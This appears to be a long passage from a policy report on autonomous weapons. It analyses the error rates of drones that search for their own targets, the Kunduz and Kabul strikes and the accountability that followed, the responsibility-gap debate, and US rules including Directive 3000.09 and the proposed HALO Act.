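Limits on duration and area both reduce *n*. If 25 civilian trucks an hour use the road, a two-hour search meets 50 of them and a 24-minute search meets 10, which cuts the chance of a wrong match from 39% to 10%. Adding a second road with the same traffic to the two-hour search raises the chance of a wrong match to 63%. This arithmetic underlies Article 36's older concern that a single human judgement is diluted when it has to cover a large area and a long time. A landmine is the extreme case, since it may stay in place for years and *n* includes everyone who walks there in that time.

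Limits on target type reduce *p*. Article 36 also uses mines to illustrate this. A typical anti-personnel mine reacts to any weight above 10 kilograms, while an anti-vehicle mine might need more than 150, so far fewer things set it off by accident. A drone that looks only for tracked rocket launchers should wrongly match fewer civilian trucks than one that looks for trucks. If *p* fell to 0.1%, the chance of at least one wrong match among 50 trucks would be about 5%.

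People are harder to profile than vehicles. An engineer quoted by RBC-Ukraine called reliable AI targeting "extremely difficult", especially for recognising soldiers on foot without advanced optics. *Enter the killer robots* (Kramer, 2026) reports Fedorov's aides as saying that Ukraine's technology focused mostly on equipment. It also describes a Ukrainian library of more than five million annotated battlefield videos, some of which show people running or hiding as a drone closes in. Civilians run and hide from drones too, so that behaviour would be a very poor basis for identifying soldiers.

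A cap on the number of engagements matters most when the mistakes are not independent. The 1% might mean that the software misreads one truck in a hundred at random, or that it always misreads a particular model of fuel tanker which makes up 1% of the traffic. In the second case, a convoy of ten such tankers would produce ten wrong matches in a row, and a cap of one or two strikes would stop the attack before anyone noticed the problem. A cap for each drone does little, however, if a commander can launch a hundred of them. With a 1% error rate, 10,000 drones making one strike each would still hit 100 wrong vehicles.

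All of this assumes that the commander knows *p*. Article 36 warns against testing a weapon only on armoured vehicles and then telling commanders that it attacks only armoured vehicles. To be 95% confident that the rate of wrong matches is below 1%, testers would have to show the software about 300 civilian trucks and get no wrong matches. They would also have to run these tests in the mud, smoke and bad light of the front, and repeat them after each significant software update.

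An area limit is easy to program as a line on a map, but it also depends on the drone locating itself correctly. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a Swedish drone chose and struck a target while relying on a map that people had drawn. Jamming can block satellite navigation as well as the operator's link, which is why the V2U navigates with onboard sensors and the Zaporizhzhia drone compared the ground with stored pictures. A drone that gets lost may search the wrong village while its software places it inside the permitted area.

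### Jamming and exposed pilots

Armies have good reasons to want drones that can finish an attack alone. Radio noise can throw a piloted drone off course seconds before impact, and the attack may then fail or hit something else. Pilots have also become prime targets. Fedorov wants robots and drones to do the fighting wherever possible because "that is how we preserve the lives of our soldiers". This is a serious moral and military argument for a country with fewer soldiers than its invader.

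Jamming, though, is a better argument for lock-on drones than for searching ones. Lock-on guidance already defeats jamming in the last stretch of the flight, after a person has chosen the target. Another solution is to control the drone through a long fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. Both armies turned to such drones on a large scale when their early AI guidance disappointed them, according to the Institute for the Study of War. CSIS notes that the cable adds weight and reduces both payload and endurance.

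The link may also fail before the operator has chosen a target. The drone could then turn back, crash in a field or start searching on its own. A rule proposed in the United States concerns what weapons may do after losing communications. Crashing wastes a drone that may have cost a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. An army that loses half its drones this way will be strongly tempted to let them search, but that loss is small compared with the harm from one drone misidentifying a target on a busy road.

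Some experts whom Kramer cites go further and argue that future weapons should have to carry AI, because a shell or an unguided bomb falls without checking what is underneath. This argument is persuasive if a searching drone would replace an artillery barrage on the same field, but less so if the drone lets commanders attack places they would never shell. No commander would bombard 200 kilometres of highway in the hope of hitting army trucks, but one might send searching drones along it.

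### Can a launch be informed enough?

Lock-on drones can meet Article 36's condition on information fairly easily. The operator has seen the particular vehicle within the last minute, so the remaining doubts are about picture quality and the reasons for thinking the vehicle is military. Before launching a searching drone, the commander has to judge that everything the drone might match as a target would be lawful to attack.

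In some places, a commander can make an informed decision to launch. For example, a commander might send a drone to a square kilometre of woodland between the two armies, where civilians left long ago and a reconnaissance drone counted four enemy armoured vehicles ten minutes earlier. The drone may search only that square, for 15 minutes, and may strike one tracked armoured vehicle. The commander doesn't know which of the four it will hit, but has a reason for attacking each of them and a fair idea of the effects. This looks close to choosing a target group, and it seems right to call the launch informed. However, a crew might climb out to surrender during the 15 minutes, and the drone would probably attack anyway.

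The highways to Crimea are a harder case. The Russian-installed head of the occupied Kherson region restricted truck traffic on one of them, the R-280, but exempted military transport, according to Militarnyi's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine Soldiers Join Strike on Russian Logistics* (2026). A Ukrainian commander who knew this could reasonably infer that a larger share of the remaining trucks were military. That lowers *n*, but it does not identify any particular truck, and a vehicle is still legally presumed civilian if there is doubt. An operator approving each Hornet strike can look for further signs that a truck is military, while a commander launching a searching drone would be relying on the restriction alone for as long as the drone stayed in the air.

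A drone could be programmed not to strike when it detects signs of protected status, such as the emblem on an ambulance, and this could save lives. Article 36 objects that such a feature reverses the legal presumption, because people and vehicles would be safe only if they displayed something the software recognises. A farmer's truck, which has no emblem, would get no protection from it. The feature is worth having as an extra check, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for the commander knowing who uses the road.

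The limits that make a launch informed also remove much of the reason to use a drone that searches for its own target. An army wants such a drone because it does not know where the enemy is. If its soldiers have watched one small wood for the past ten minutes, they could often choose a vehicle themselves and use a lock-on drone. Searching within tight limits is still useful at the front when targets are moving under cover, or when jamming is too heavy for any operator to get a picture. These uses are much narrower than hunting along supply roads for hours.

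Without a data link, there may also be no video or operator's log to examine afterwards, according to Small Wars Journal. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned what the drones were programmed to find only because some failed to explode and their computers were unencrypted. To answer for such attacks, an army could keep a copy of each drone's target profile, search area and time limit, along with the name of the officer who approved the launch and how old that officer's information was.

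## Who answered for two mistaken strikes: Kunduz 2015 and Kabul 2021

Records of an attack are useful only if someone holds people to account, which is hard even when people carry out every step themselves. US forces destroyed a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz in 2015, and killed an aid worker and nine other civilians in Kabul in 2021. Neither strike involved an autonomous weapon, and in both cases investigators could question the people who made the decisions.

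### The hospital in Kunduz

The Taliban captured Kunduz in late September 2015, and American special forces helped Afghan units fight their way back in. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, also known as Doctors Without Borders) ran a trauma hospital there. MSF (2015) reports that it emailed the hospital's coordinates to the US military again on 29 September and American officials confirmed receipt. According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), the hospital had been on the no-strike list for almost a year, and at least 35 people had received its location by email.

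The hospital in Kunduz was attacked by an AC-130 gunship, a large aircraft that circles its target while firing. On the evening of 2 October 2015, it took off 69 minutes early to support troops in a fight, so its crew missed the usual briefing. Headquarters emailed the no-strike data without checking that it arrived, but a communications system on the aircraft failed and the files never reached the crew. Over Kunduz, the pilot had to avoid a threat from the ground, which made it harder for the crew to locate targets precisely.

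Afghan forces were about to raid an intelligence service compound that the Taliban had seized. The American ground force commander passed its coordinates to the gunship through a controller, a soldier who directs air strikes by radio. From the aircraft's position, the coordinates seemed to point to an empty field. The nearest large compound, about 300 metres away, was the hospital. The navigator asked whether this was the target, and 15 seconds later the controller said yes. Neither the controller nor the commander could see it, and both relied on what their Afghan partners told them.

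The crew nearly discovered the mistake. Once the aircraft was directly overhead, a sensor operator re-entered the coordinates and found a different compound, the correct one. The operator wanted to be "100% sure" before the crew declared anyone hostile. The navigator replied "Copy", but told the controller only that the coordinates had led to a field, and asked for a description. The description included an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The hospital had a covered gate on its north side and the real target did not, so the crew settled on the hospital. One of them later wrote that the description had left them with "100% certainty".

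By then the controller had declared nine people walking around the hospital to be hostile, because the Taliban supposedly held the compound. The ground force commander said he had heard gunfire and believed the Afghan convoy was pinned down near its target, but the convoy was about nine kilometres away and not under attack, as the gunship's crew could see. The crew had watched the hospital for 68 minutes and seen no hostile act. About a minute before firing, a crew member radioed the target's coordinates to headquarters, where nobody acknowledged or plotted them.

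The gunship opened fire at 2:08 a.m., and MSF reached an American officer by telephone at 2:19. Headquarters asked the crew whether any shots had strayed onto the hospital to the south. The crew answered that every shot was landing in and around the T-shaped building, which was the hospital. The firing stopped at 2:38, after 211 rounds. The inquiry counted at least 30 dead, and MSF later put the number at 42.

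The ground force commander authorised this strike, the controller cleared the crew to fire, and the pilot consented. All three were positive actions, but each person trusted that someone else had identified the target. Merel Ekelhof argues that control belongs to the whole organisation, which describes this arrangement well, but here the organisation had all the facts it needed and never put them together.

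Major General William Hickman, who led the inquiry, found that the ground force commander and the aircraft commander each had "a duty to know, and available resources to know" that the compound was protected. He also found that one officer "willfully violated" the rules of engagement by ordering an offensive strike under rules meant for self-defence. The officer's name is redacted, but the context suggests it was the ground force commander.

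The inquiry identified 16 people, including a general, whose conduct might warrant discipline, according to U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016). Commanders removed one officer from command and used written reprimands, counselling and retraining for others, but brought no criminal charges. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* notes that a reprimand can block promotion and that the services could still dismiss people. These penalties are real but mild for a strike that killed at least 30 people. MSF said the inquiry's findings demonstrated "gross negligence", according to the BBC's *Kunduz bombing*.

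### Eight hours behind a white car

In Kabul, the US strike team had much more time but still misunderstood what it saw. On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation, a bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians at the airport. US forces had intelligence reports that the next attack would involve a white Toyota Corolla.

General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of US Central Command, described the Kabul strike at a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). On the morning of 29 August, up to six Reaper drones were watching a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K. A white Corolla stopped there at 8:52, and its occupants collected a bag. The drones followed the car for the next eight hours as it picked people up, dropped them off and visited an office of an American charity, Nutrition and Education International. In the afternoon,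 men loaded it with items the analysts took for explosives. At 4:51 the car backed into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport, and two minutes later a missile hit it.

The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old who worked for the charity. Journalists at The New York Times later used security-camera footage to show that he had been loading containers of water. The missile also killed three of his children, a cousin and five other children, the youngest aged two, according to CIVIC, an organisation that campaigns for civilians in conflict.

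Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, attributed the strike to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", as Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) reported. Confirmation bias can turn eight hours of weak evidence into near certainty, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there was initially a 10% chance that the car belonged to attackers, and analysts then saw five separate things, such as men loading jugs, each 1.25 times as likely from an attacker as from an aid worker. The chance should have risen to only about 25%. If the analysts expected a bomb and treated each observation as four times as likely from an attacker, they would have been 99% sure.

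They also missed evidence that should have stopped the strike whoever was driving. The video showed a child in the courtyard two minutes before launch, but nobody noticed at the time, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. Truthout, citing The New York Times, reports that analysts said within minutes of the strike that civilians might have died, and within three hours had assessed that at least three children were dead. It contrasts this with officials' early public statement that there were "no indications" of civilian harm. Three days after the strike, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called it "righteous". Gnych and Purkiss (2021) note that McKenzie admitted the mistake on 17 September, after three news organisations had investigated the strike.

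McKenzie told reporters, "I am fully responsible for this strike and its tragic outcome." But Said found no violation of law and no negligence, and left discipline to commanders. In December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted their recommendation not to punish anyone, including McKenzie.

Said defended the people involved by pointing out that he had weeks to study the evidence, while they had hours (Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*). He called their conclusion "not unreasonable", according to The Washington Times (2021). His defense has some merit, because the first compound does seem to have been linked to ISIS-K, which fired rockets from it the next day, and a bomber had just got through and killed Americans.

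It is a better defence of individual analysts than of the people who organised their work. McKenzie said that this "was not a rushed strike", but also that his forces had no time to study the car's normal routine. Both may be true, and together they suggest that a strike cell can watch for hours without anyone being assigned to look for an innocent explanation. A source quoted in The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) complained that such inquiries "never look at the big picture". After Kunduz, General John Campbell, who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, had similarly struck out several of Hickman's broader findings as unrelated to the immediate cause.

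### What each legal route must prove

To convict someone of the war crime of attacking civilians, a prosecutor generally has to prove intent. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, an honest mistake of fact is a defence if it left the person without the required intent or knowledge. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, in which a person sees a serious risk to civilians and goes ahead anyway. Central Command wrote that the war crime label is "typically reserved for intentional acts", which leaves out recklessness. Hickman described the ground force commander's breach of the rules on when to use force as wilful, but that did not mean the commander knew he was attacking a hospital.

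Nobody faced criminal charges over the Kunduz strike, although under American military law neglect can be enough for dereliction of duty, even without intent. Commanders chose administrative measures because the errors were unintentional and equipment had failed. The ICC could in principle have examined both strikes, since Afghanistan is a member, but in September 2021 its prosecutor decided to give American conduct in Afghanistan a lower priority.

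Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty if subordinates commit crimes that the commander knew or should have known about and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish. At Kunduz this could have applied to officers above the ground force commander, who was himself directly responsible for the strike he authorised. But the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and the military found none. This requirement would be even harder to meet with an autonomous weapon, because a machine cannot commit a crime.

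A state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches an international obligation, whether or not any individual is found guilty. Soldiers' official acts count as the state's even when the soldiers exceed their orders. Kunduz appears to meet both requirements, since American troops fired and Campbell concluded that some of them had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict. The obstacle was the lack of a court. Survivors cannot sue a state at the International Court of Justice, the Afghan government depended on American support and brought no case, and American law generally bars claims for combat damage. MSF asked for an inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, but the American and Afghan governments did not give the required consent.

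Victims mostly depend on voluntary payments, called *ex gratia* because the payer admits no legal liability. After Kunduz, the military made condolence payments to more than 170 people and families and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. After Kabul, the Pentagon offered the family condolence payments and help leaving Afghanistan.

| Route | What someone has to prove | Kunduz | Kabul |
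|---|---|---|---|
| War crime | Intent to attack civilians or a protected place; some courts accept recklessness | The military found no intent | The military found no violation of law |
| Command responsibility | A subordinate's crime that the commander should have prevented or punished | The military found no such crime | The military found no such crime |
| State responsibility | Conduct by the state's forces that breaches international law | Campbell found breaches, but no court heard a claim | The Pentagon found no breach |
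| Military discipline | A failure of duty or a breach of orders | Removal from command, reprimands, retraining | Nobody punished |
| Voluntary payment | Nothing | Payments to families, and money for rebuilding | Payments offered |

Kunduz may have led to more discipline than most mistaken strikes. The New York Times obtained the U.S. military's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties from its air war in the Middle East. In one case, American forces bombed a building in Ramadi, Iraq, after watching a man drag a "heavy object" into it, and the object turned out to be a child. None of the failures the newspaper described when introducing the archive had led to a finding of wrongdoing.

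### The responsibility gap

These cases bear on a well-known objection to autonomous weapons. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn would open a "responsibility gap", because nobody could predict or control them well enough to answer fairly for what they did. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Put together, it goes like this:

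1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon will sometimes kill people whom neither its designers nor its commander could have foreseen it killing.
3. The weapon cannot take the blame, because punishing a machine makes no sense.
4. So there will be deaths for which nobody can fairly take the blame.
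5. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
6. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Matthias argued that the responsibility gap exists, and Sparrow drew the moral conclusion about war. If Said was right that nobody was at fault for the ten civilian deaths in Kabul, the gap can arise without any autonomy. The demand that someone be responsible for every death would then condemn a good deal of ordinary warfare too. Sparrow could reply that in Kabul one can ask whether each analyst's judgement was reasonable, whereas a machine's classification can be wrong but not careless. That difference seems real, but it matters only if somebody asks whether the judgements were reasonable and acts on the answer.

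Susanne Burri answers the gap argument by saying that a conscientious commander will deploy such a weapon only where it can reliably tell whom it may attack. A commander who sends it elsewhere is to blame for the result. Her reply closes much of the gap. In the earlier example, the searching drone had a 39% chance of wrongly matching at least one of 50 civilian trucks. A commander who knew that figure and launched anyway could not claim that a driver's death was unforeseeable, even without knowing which driver would die. If testers had hidden the software's error rate, the blame would shift to them.

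A 39% risk may be morally outrageous but hard to fit into a crime that requires intent, so a person can be morally responsible without being criminally liable. A weapon will also sometimes kill a farmer even though the testers tested it honestly and the commander chose a sensible area. Nobody is to blame for that, just as nobody is to blame when a well-maintained shell has a hidden fault. This gap in responsibility is tolerable only if such cases are rare and someone is still obliged to help the farmer's family.

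Others reply that the state is always responsible. A state cannot disown its weapon, but responsibility also requires that it broke a rule. As Kabul illustrates, a state can accept that the missile was its own and still deny that it broke any. Treaties can remove this obstacle. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for damage on the ground without proof of fault, and the Soviet Union paid Canada three million Canadian dollars after a nuclear-powered satellite came down there in 1978. Rebecca Crootof has proposed a comparable system of "war torts", under which states would compensate people harmed by autonomous weapons. This would help victims more than anything done after Kabul, but it would do less to change how officers behave, because the money would come from the treasury.

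### Naming someone in advance

A third reply is to assign responsibility before the attack, to keep a long chain of people from all blaming one another. The proposed HALO Act in the United States would do this through a "designated commander", and the Geneva text of September 2026 also addresses accountability. Navies have long assigned responsibility in advance. A captain may lose command if the ship runs aground, even if the captain was asleep at the time.

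Whether this is fair depends on the consequences for the assigned person. It is fair to require the officer to explain the attack, correct the causes and perhaps give up the command, because the officer accepted those duties along with the authority. Imprisoning someone because they didn't know a fact they could not have known would be unfair. Ignorance is a poor excuse, though, when the person could have found out. The gunship crew knew they didn't have the no-strike list and could have radioed headquarters to ask. An officer who launches an autonomous weapon without asking how often its software mistakes a bus for a military truck would be in a similar position.

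The officer must also be able to refuse. If superiors withhold the test results and demand 50 launches a day, the named commander is merely a convenient person to punish. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. The opposite danger is that a commander is named as responsible but faces no consequences. McKenzie publicly accepted full responsibility and lost neither rank nor pay. To avoid both dangers, the rules would have to state what the commander is entitled to know, when the commander must refuse, and what the consequences are for not refusing.

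### What an autonomous weapon would have to record

Hickman's inquiry could check people's accounts against extensive recordings. The ground force commander said the Afghan convoy was under fire near its target, but the gunship's video and the convoy's tracking data showed it near the airfield. A visit to the commander's position confirmed that he could not have seen the target from there. The inquiry called his version of events "internally inconsistent, implausible".

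| Question | What answered it at Kunduz | What an autonomous weapon would have to record |
|---|---|---|
| What did the attackers see? | The gunship's video | Sensor images from the search, the choice of target and the final approach |
| Why did they choose this target? | Recordings of the crew talking | The objects considered, their scores and the exact software version |
| Where did they think it was? | Coordinates sent just before firing | The weapon's estimated position and the likely error |
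| Did they know about protected places? | Email records and the no-strike database | Which no-strike list was on board, its date and the result of each check |
| Who approved the attack, and why? | Radio recordings and interviews | The officer's name, the information on the officer's screen and the known error rates |
| Could anyone have stopped it? | Telephone and radio records | When the link failed, and whether an order to abort was sent or received |

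A target profile and a list of scores do not explain a choice the way the crew's conversation did. But investigators can rerun software, which they can't do with a crew. If the weapon saved its original images and investigators have the same version of the software, they could remove the trailer from the images and see whether the program still chose the truck. A log that holds only the final score would be of little use for this.

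Automation could also have prevented the Kunduz strike. A simple program that compared the target's coordinates with the no-strike list would have raised an alarm before the first shot. The military has since loaded the list onto its aircraft before take-off, so crews depend less on messages sent during the flight.

Recovering the log is the hardest part, because an attack drone usually destroys itself. A drone that picks its target 20 seconds before impact and can transmit 100 kilobits a second could send about 250 kilobytes, enough for a compressed picture or two and some data, but not much video. If jamming blocks the link, the drone can send nothing. A second drone could collect the record, or the first could carry a recorder built to survive the explosion, which would add weight and expense.

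Even a complete log is of limited use if only the army can read it. Said's report on Kabul, for which his team interviewed 29 people under oath, is classified, according to the Pentagon's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone* (2023) reports that the public got 66 partly redacted pages of Central Command's earlier investigation only after The New York Times went to court. An independent body could keep a sealed copy of each log and open it when someone credibly reports civilian deaths. The rules could also treat an attack whose log is missing as unlawful unless the army proves otherwise, which would give armies a reason to build weapons whose records survive.

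## United States rules on human judgment over the use of force

The United States adopted a written policy on autonomous weapons in November 2012, five months before Article 36 proposed its three conditions. The policy, Directive 3000.09, is an internal Pentagon rule that can be rewritten without asking Congress. The original version set guidelines "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The Department of Defense's January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, keeps that aim. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and never mentions meaningful human control.

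### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Under the directive, engineers must design weapons "to allow commanders and operators to exercise" appropriate judgment. A weapon that allows a commander to exercise such judgment can meet this requirement even if no commander ever does. The glossary defines 17 terms, but not "appropriate" or "judgment".

People who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must also act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. Commanders must use each weapon in a way that fits its testing and approval, and the armed services must certify that operators are properly trained. If the Pentagon approved a drone for attacking tanks in a desert, a commander would probably need a new approval before using it to attack trucks in a town.

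The directive also requires a weapon's controls to show clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the machine will perform, and to give feedback on the system's status, so that operators can make "informed and appropriate decisions". This might have helped the Patriot director who ordered launchers to ready in 2003, apparently without realising that a battery in automatic mode would fire. But this information is about the machine, whereas Article 36's condition on information mainly concerns the situation on the ground, such as who is using the road below a drone.

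Testers must try each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. If engineers later change the software, testers must check that the safety features still work. The directive sets no maximum error rate. An under secretary oversees "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". The directive explains that minimising failures means reducing the risk to acceptable levels, since the only way to remove it would be never to attack. That's reasonable, but a commander launching a drone that searches for targets would need to know the actual figure. The nearest requirement in the directive is to train commanders in the system's capabilities and limitations.

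Most autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before full development, and again before they enter service. Each time, the officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon allows appropriate human judgment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review. Neither do supervised systems that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones by firing at objects such as incoming missiles, or autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. All of these weapons must still meet the directive's rules on judgment and testing. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

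### One activation, many strikes

The directive does not require a human act for each attack. It permits autonomous weapons and sets out how they get approved. For example, a commander might launch a drone that carries ten small missiles and searches a stretch of road for six hours. If the drone has passed its review and the commander has taken appropriate care, it can make all ten strikes with no human act after the launch.

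The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it can't, it must stop or request more input. This should keep a drone from straying outside the intended area, but it doesn't prevent a commander from choosing an area as large as a province.

The directive permits weapons that select and engage targets without anyone approving each engagement, and it doesn't contain the phrase "in the loop". Yet a Pentagon official said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The official may have been describing current practice, or may have counted the person who switches the weapon on, although by that definition the user of almost any weapon is in the loop.

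The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons also depends partly on intentions, because a semi-autonomous weapon need only be "intended" to engage only targets that an operator has selected. The category includes fire-and-forget missiles that could home in on something else, provided that crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the selected target will be in the seeker's view. Just Security points out that some weapons that can act fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The directive would require a senior review before a commander used such a weapon to search for targets, but the weapon could technically be used that way without one.

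Like other rules on autonomous weapons, the directive does not apply to software that only proposes targets, so its testing and interface requirements did not cover Maven's role in planning strikes on Iran.

The directive repeats a Pentagon principle that personnel remain responsible for their use of AI. It requires that relevant staff be able to audit the technology, but it doesn't require anyone to name an officer responsible for an attack or to keep a record of the attack.

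### The 90-day rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. No report of a new directive seems to have appeared by early December, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or issued an unpublished version.

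The memorandum suggests what an update might contain. It calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and blames earlier administrations for too much bureaucracy. It also says that AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that America's competitors have "little regard for appropriate human oversight", but it does not mention human judgment over the use of force.

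The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. If the new directive adopted that as its main standard, a commander could meet it by launching a drone, reviewing the results of the first few strikes and adjusting the settings. That would be a weaker requirement than judgment before each attack. The memorandum's paragraph on accountability lists obligations concerning censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, but none concerning people killed by mistake in another country.

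Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, objected to the speed of the rewrite. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) argued that weaker safeguards would endanger American troops as well as civilians, and that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing local people so that an ally would close its bases to US forces. This argument would matter even to a defense secretary with no interest in civilian harm. Gallego also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to civilian harm. NOTUS reported about a week later that he had not received a reply.

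Michael Horowitz, whose research on automation bias and human control was discussed earlier, worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official. He told NOTUS that he was less worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. The two Patriot shootings are a reason for caution, since the Army surely wanted Patriot to be reliable, yet Hawley still found Patriot training too short 14 years later. Outsiders also can't easily judge how well the existing review works, because the Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through it, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

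Other Pentagon rules are also changing. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, based on internal documents, that the department approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April. The new version reportedly could lead to greater use of AI in designating targets. If so, the 2018 manual may no longer describe who does what between suspecting a target and striking it.

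Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, reported on 30 September). An internal memo obtained by Vincent sets a target of 7 January for nominating its commander and 1 October 2027 for a first working version (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Creating a combatant command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

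The new command would have "service-like authorities", so it might both develop weapons and decide how forces use them. Under the current directive, the services design and test weapons and certify operators, while combatant commanders must use the weapons as approved. If one headquarters did both jobs, it could fix problems quickly because complaints from the field would reach the people who write the software. But it would also be checking its own work, and its mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons fast. The senior review would be the main outside check, so it would matter more than it does now.

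### Putting judgment into law

Because the Pentagon can change its own directive, some members of Congress want to put parts of it into law. The Senate's version of the defence bill for fiscal 2027 would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without the "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS. It would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon and require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons.

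The bill would extend the standard from weapons to planning, where the mistakes in Minab happened, but it does not define appropriate judgment. Officers in Gaza described spending 20 seconds checking whether a target was a man. Such a check would add some human judgment to a plan, and the bill's wording would give a court or a congressional committee little basis for finding it insufficient.

The House Armed Services Committee's version would instead direct the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 to cover mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". If the revised directive applied the existing rules on testing and feedback to planning software, someone would at least have to test whether a system like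 Maven can detect old data.

The House version is less specific than the Senate's and leaves more to the Pentagon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, published in July. It was then still uncertain whether the full Congress would pass the Senate's rules.

### The HALO Act and the three conditions

On 8 June, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a more detailed bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act. The Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee. Much of it copies Directive 3000.09, but several clauses go further. These clauses apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets.

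Its accountability clause requires the Pentagon to identify a "designated commander" who is accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements", however much AI contributed. That commander must also exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". This is much stronger than requiring only that a system's design allow judgment, and it would prevent everyone involved from blaming the software.

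The words "class of engagements" weaken the bill's accountability clause, because the bill doesn't define a class or limit its size. Suppose a general is named as accountable for all drone strikes on military vehicles in a sector during March, and the 412th strike hits a bus. The Pentagon would have complied with the clause even if the general hadn't known about that strike beforehand. The clause wouldn't have required anyone to look at the road that day and accept responsibility for attacking there.

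The drafters may have been thinking of missile defence, where nobody can name an officer separately for every interception. But another clause already exempts most such systems. A narrower definition of a class would help. It could limit a class to a single type of target in one area over a few hours, based on one set of information, so that the class is about as large as an attack that somebody can judge.

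The definition of the designated commander, "the highest ranking commissioned officer within the chain of command" with authority over the weapon, causes another problem. In the war with Iran, that might have been Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command. If the clause had applied to every strike, he would have had to judge about 340 a day. At one minute each, that is almost six hours a day, and a minute is too short to discover that a naval building has become a school. In practice he would have relied on his staff, so the person accountable would not have been the person with the information. A lower-ranking officer who approves the particular mission would be a better choice, with senior commanders answering for the time, staff and test results they provide.

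The bill requires a weapon to give operators feedback, in real or near-real time, on "the quality and sufficiency of the data inputs relied upon". The 2023 directive has no such requirement for individual missions. A good display might warn an operator that a target's coordinates rest on seven-year-old imagery, or that smoke is blocking the drone's camera. Operators would not receive this feedback from a searching drone that has lost its link.

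The bill also requires procedures and training that make operators "analyze the output". It does not require anyone to know why the software picked a particular object or who is near it. Testing "may" examine whether operators have enough time and can reject a recommendation. Many people in the experiments followed a robot that was guessing, so that test should be compulsory.

The condition on positive action gets the least attention. The bill requires limits on targets, area and time, and a weapon may not widen them without explicit human authorisation. The designated commander must also review any use of force against "previously unauthorized targets". But if a commander authorises all trucks on a certain road, nothing in the bill clearly requires another human act before each truck is hit. (The same clause lists "actions contravening applicable law" among the things that need the commander's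 review, as though a review could make them acceptable. That is presumably a drafting mistake, since another section prohibits unlawful uses.)

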